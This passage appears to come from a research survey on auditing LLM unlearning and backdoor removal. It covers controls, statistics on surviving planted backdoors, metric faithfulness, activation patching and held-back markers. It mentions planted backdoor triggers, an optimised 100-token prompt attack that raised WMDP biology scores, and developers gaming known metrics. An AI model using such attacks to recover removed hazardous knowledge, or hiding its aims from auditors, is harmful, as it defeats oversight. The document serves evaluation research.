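| A model that never had the target | Give it the same retraining, prompts and probes | Mistaking guesses, or knowledge that the test itself supplied, for knowledge that survived |
| General damage | Test unrelated abilities, and related knowledge the model should keep | Mistaking a broken model for a successful removal |

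Researchers should run both clean and untargeted training as controls, since training on plain web text and training on pirate talk had very different effects on planted triggers. They should credit a removal method only with effects beyond those of both controls.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues shows why decoys are needed. They took a model that had only partly learned its canaries and couldn't recite any, then trained it on 3,000 examples of finding items on a screen. The average loss on the first 20 tokens of the canaries fell by 0.0070, as if the model remembered them better. But the loss on the full secret codes rose by 0.0076, and the model still couldn't recite any. It may have become better at predicting text in that format, in which case the loss on decoys would have fallen too. Fan and colleagues did not test decoys on this model, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

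The 42 controls used random noise scaled to match the size of the trained change. Noise is a lenient control because a random change rarely affects anything the model uses. A stricter control would train the model on an unrelated task until its weights had moved equally far.

A model that was never taught the material is useful for judging prompts as well as retraining. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that searches for a 100-token string to put before every question. The attack had raised an unlearned model's WMDP biology score to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could contain those answers.

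That calculation shows only that there is enough room. As a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorised the WMDP biology questions, then optimised a string on that copy. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied answers, or it may have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, an auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model couldn't conclude that unlearning had failed.

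The damage check matters most when a method looks unusually hard to reverse. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods on a model that handles images and text. Gradient ascent had the best robustness score, 0.881, which combines resistance to retraining, hostile prompts and other attacks. But the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.421 to 0.066. It resisted attempts to recover the knowledge probably because it could no longer answer most questions on any subject. A test of general subjects would catch this case, but detecting narrower damage requires questions close to the target, like the adjacent material that Ataee and Triantafillou used.

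### How many targets survive

In Huang and colleagues' models with several backdoors, removing one known backdoor left 8 of 60 others still working, a false-negative rate of 13%. Here the rate is the share of cases with the marker gone in which the target is still present, because that is what the auditor wants to know. In medicine, "false-negative rate" usually means the share of all cases of a disease that a test misses, which can be a very different number.

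Sixty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. For a measured rate p in n independent cases, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 8/60, it runs from about 7% to 24%.

The true uncertainty is greater because the 60 cases weren't independent. They came from a much smaller number of models, and the survivors were concentrated in cases where the removed backdoor responded to a range of internet addresses. If cases come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

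n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As a hypothetical example, if the 60 cases came in groups of six with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would be equivalent to 24 independent cases. The interval would then run from about 5% to 32%.

Another approach is to resample whole groups. Fan and colleagues had 60 measurements for each condition, but these came from the same 20 canaries in three training runs. They repeatedly drew three runs at random, with repeats allowed, then drew 20 canaries within each. This accounts for some of the dependence, but three runs are too few to show how much results vary between runs, and Fan and colleagues treat their intervals as descriptive only.

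A test with no survivors can also look more reassuring than it should. If the true survival rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases, all with the target gone | Survival rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A marker that misses no targets in 20 trials could still miss one in seven in the long run. To show that the miss rate is below about 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent cases with no misses, far more than most experiments with planted backdoors have.

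The count also depends on the definition of removal. Huang and colleagues treated a backdoor as cleared if it worked less than 5% of the time, and they didn't retrain the models to see whether silent backdoors would return. If some of the 52 would have returned, the false-negative rate is higher than 13%.

### Scoring unlearning metrics on models with known contents

For knowledge, the largest tests of this kind compare many unlearning metrics at once. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) scored 12 metrics on two qualities they call faithfulness and robustness.

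Faithfulness measures how well a metric separates models that have particular knowledge from models that lack it. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B, half of them on facts from 400 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors. Some of these 30 models trained on the original questions and answers, and others on paraphrases or biographies. The other 30 never trained on the facts, but some trained on similar material, such as wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to score well by detecting format. The faithfulness score is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the metric than a randomly chosen model without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

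To measure robustness, they took models that a metric rated as unlearned and changed them in two ways. One was quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. It adds no knowledge, so the score shouldn't rise. The other was one pass of training on the removed data, which should raise the score about as much in an unlearned model as in a never-taught one. The two robustness scores are

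Q = min(score before / score after, 1),

R = min(rise in the never-taught model / rise in the unlearned model, 1).

They left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, since a developer wouldn't release those.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that these formulas penalise a metric only when the score rises too much. They use a version that also counts changes in the other direction:

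R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in never-taught| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in never-taught|).

If the score rises by 0.05 in the unlearned model and by 0.20 in the never-taught one, the original formula gives a perfect 1, while the new one gives 0.4. Lee, Kim and Jo tested 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests of 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text. Each cell below gives faithfulness first, then robustness to relearning:

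| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio (preference for the right answer over a similar wrong one) | 0.95, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.99 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the right answer) | 0.79, 0.48 | 0.72, 0.20 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.92, 0.79 |
| Min-K (a test of whether a text was in the training data) | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.91, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
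| Extraction Strength (how little of an answer the model needs in order to complete it) | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.77 | – |
| Activation patching | – | 0.97, 0.90 | – |

Truth Ratio was the most faithful metric in the first study, but during relearning its score rose much faster in unlearned models than in never-taught ones, so many models it rated as unlearned had probably kept some of the target knowledge. Extraction Strength had the best combined score in that study. On the image model, BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best combined score, and Truth Ratio was almost perfectly robust to relearning. A metric's record on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

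The faithfulness test also leaves out the case that matters most to an auditor, because none of its 60 models had undergone unlearning. A high score shows that a metric tracks knowledge in ordinary trained models, but an intervention can break that link. The robustness tests use unlearned models, but nobody knows what knowledge those models contain, and the set of models differs between metrics because each metric's own scores determine which models qualify. Kaleem's models with frozen lower layers are closer to what auditors need because they had undergone unlearning and still held the facts.

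Activation patching, the best metric in Lee, Kim and Jo's comparison, measures whether another model could use what is left in the unlearned model's activations. It needs an original model that knows the facts, a never-taught model and the unlearned model. At each layer, they replace the original model's activations, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with those of another model. They then record how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. If the drop is D₀ with activations from the never-taught model and D₁ with activations from the unlearned one, the erasure at that layer is

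D₁ / D₀, limited to between 0 and 1.

The final score is a D₀-weighted average over the layers where D₀ is above 0.05. In one example, the right answer was "historical fiction" and the developer's method had trained the model to say "I don't know". At layer 13, D₀ was 1.299 and D₁ was 0.299, so only 23% of the knowledge had gone. The overall score for this question was 0.209. The logit lens gave 0.801, which would have suggested that the answer was mostly erased.

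Lee, Kim and Jo also checked the score on partial removal, which matters for any plot of target against marker. They trained models with 10%, 50% or all of the relevant data left out. The one-billion-parameter models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, and the eight-billion-parameter models scored 0.10, 0.46 and 1.00.

Patching is also limited because it tests activations rather than weights. If a method like RMU fills the activations with junk, patching them into the original model would lower the probability of the right answer, and the score would indicate erasure even if the weights still held the knowledge. A badly damaged model could score close to 1 for the same reason.

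The score also requires a never-taught model, which developers of large models rarely have. Lee, Kim and Jo found that averaging the drops D₁, which doesn't require one, ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the score (rank correlation 0.994). An auditor could use this average to tell which of two models had lost more, but not whether either had lost enough.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

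Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Trials often measure blood pressure or tumour size instead of strokes or deaths, which take years to count. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use such a substitute as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that these substitutes can mislead doctors about a treatment's benefits and provide little information about its harms.

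Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the statistical work back to a 1989 paper by Prentice. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the outcome that matters. Leaving aside the timing of events, Prentice's main criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of their outcome. If a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart in some other way, patients on the drug will do worse than their blood pressure predicts, and the criterion fails. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average outcome.

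The criterion is hard to confirm. Researchers usually check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome disappears after they adjust for the surrogate, but a small trial may miss an effect that remains. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites this lack of statistical power as a main reason a single trial was seldom enough. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that a surrogate can meet the criteria even if the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome have no causal link, partly because the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. In the worst case, a treatment harms patients even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate readings go with better outcomes.

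Later methods compare effects across many trials. For each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its effect on the outcome, β_i. They calculate R²_trial, the share of the variation in β_i that α_i explains. A separate figure measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients. A surrogate can do well on the individual measure but badly on R²_trial, and a new treatment's approval depends on R²_trial. Some agencies set a minimum R², while some researchers calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real effect on the outcome.

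An auditor could treat each unlearning method as a trial. Prentice's criterion would then require that, once we know a model's WMDP score, learning which method produced the model adds no information about its knowledge. This is plainly false of RMU and data filtering. To illustrate the trial-level measure, we can use the four methods that Xiao and colleagues tested, taking the score straight after unlearning as the marker and the score after retraining as a stand-in for the target. R² is 0.96 for biology and 0.40 for cybersecurity. Neither figure means much, because three of the four methods are versions of one another and the marker scores differ by less than nine points, with a standard error of at least 3.5 points on each. A serious attempt would need dozens of dissimilar methods.

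### From planted targets to real ones

All of these tests measure coupling on targets that researchers planted, and a hidden behaviour that arose on its own could respond differently. More tests of the same kind can't remove this doubt, so it is more useful to vary the planted targets in ways real ones might differ, such as how early the model learned them, how much data was involved and how closely they are tied to other abilities. If the coupling holds across all of these variations, it is more reasonable to expect it in a real case. If it depends strongly on one factor, the auditor should limit the claim accordingly.

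Researchers can also use targets that nobody planted, as long as they can build a model without them. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology by filtering the training data, and other researchers have compared models trained with and without Korean. Researchers have no equivalent for a model that hides its aims, because nobody knows which data to leave out.

The other main limit is that developers respond to the markers they know about, even if they never train on them directly. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each unlearning method using the same forgetting and usefulness scores they reported. They did not use the robustness tests to choose settings, so those results are less likely to overstate how well the methods work.

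Dorna and colleagues compared unlearning methods, choosing settings by how much the models had forgotten and how useful they remained. They then ran tests that had played no part in that choice, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on the removed texts. NPO did well on the first kind of score, with 0.52 for forgetting compared with 0.31 for a never-taught model. On the second, where a never-taught model scores 1, it scored 0.06. This shows that the chosen model was easy to tell apart from a never-taught one, but not necessarily that it still had the knowledge, because a model that has suppressed the texts too strongly also behaves unlike one that never saw them.

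### Several markers, and markers held back

A second marker helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose that each of two markers misses 13% of targets. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same target only about 1.8% of the time. With a correlation of φ between the failures, the joint rate is

p² + φp(1 − p).

At φ = 0.5 this is 7.6%, and at φ = 1 the second marker adds nothing. Two sets of multiple-choice questions would probably be close to φ = 1. A probe and a relearning test are more likely to fail separately, as they did on Kaleem's RMU models, where the relearning test found something and the probe didn't. Requiring every marker to be absent raises the rate of false alarms.

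Held-back markers protect against a developer who has optimised on the known ones, deliberately or not. They have to differ from the known markers in more than wording. WMDP's private questions, for instance, are too similar to the public ones. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) takes a better approach, using substitute texts related to the material the developer wanted to remove. Across three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods, existing metrics gave inconsistent results for the substitutes and the original texts. In one case, developers had tried to remove a book from a Llama 3 model, and the substitutes scored as less thoroughly unlearned than the book.

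A held-back marker loses value each time the developer learns the result. If a version that still has the target has a 5% chance of passing, and the developer submits ten such versions with independent chances, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Auditors can limit this by restricting the number of attempts, reporting results only at the end, or using a new marker each time. Even a good metric has the same problem once developers adopt it. When Lee, Kim and Jo added their patching score to the rule for choosing settings, the chosen NPO model's patching score rose from 0.62 to about 0.82. The new model may well have lost more of the knowledge, but an auditor would need another measurement to confirm it.
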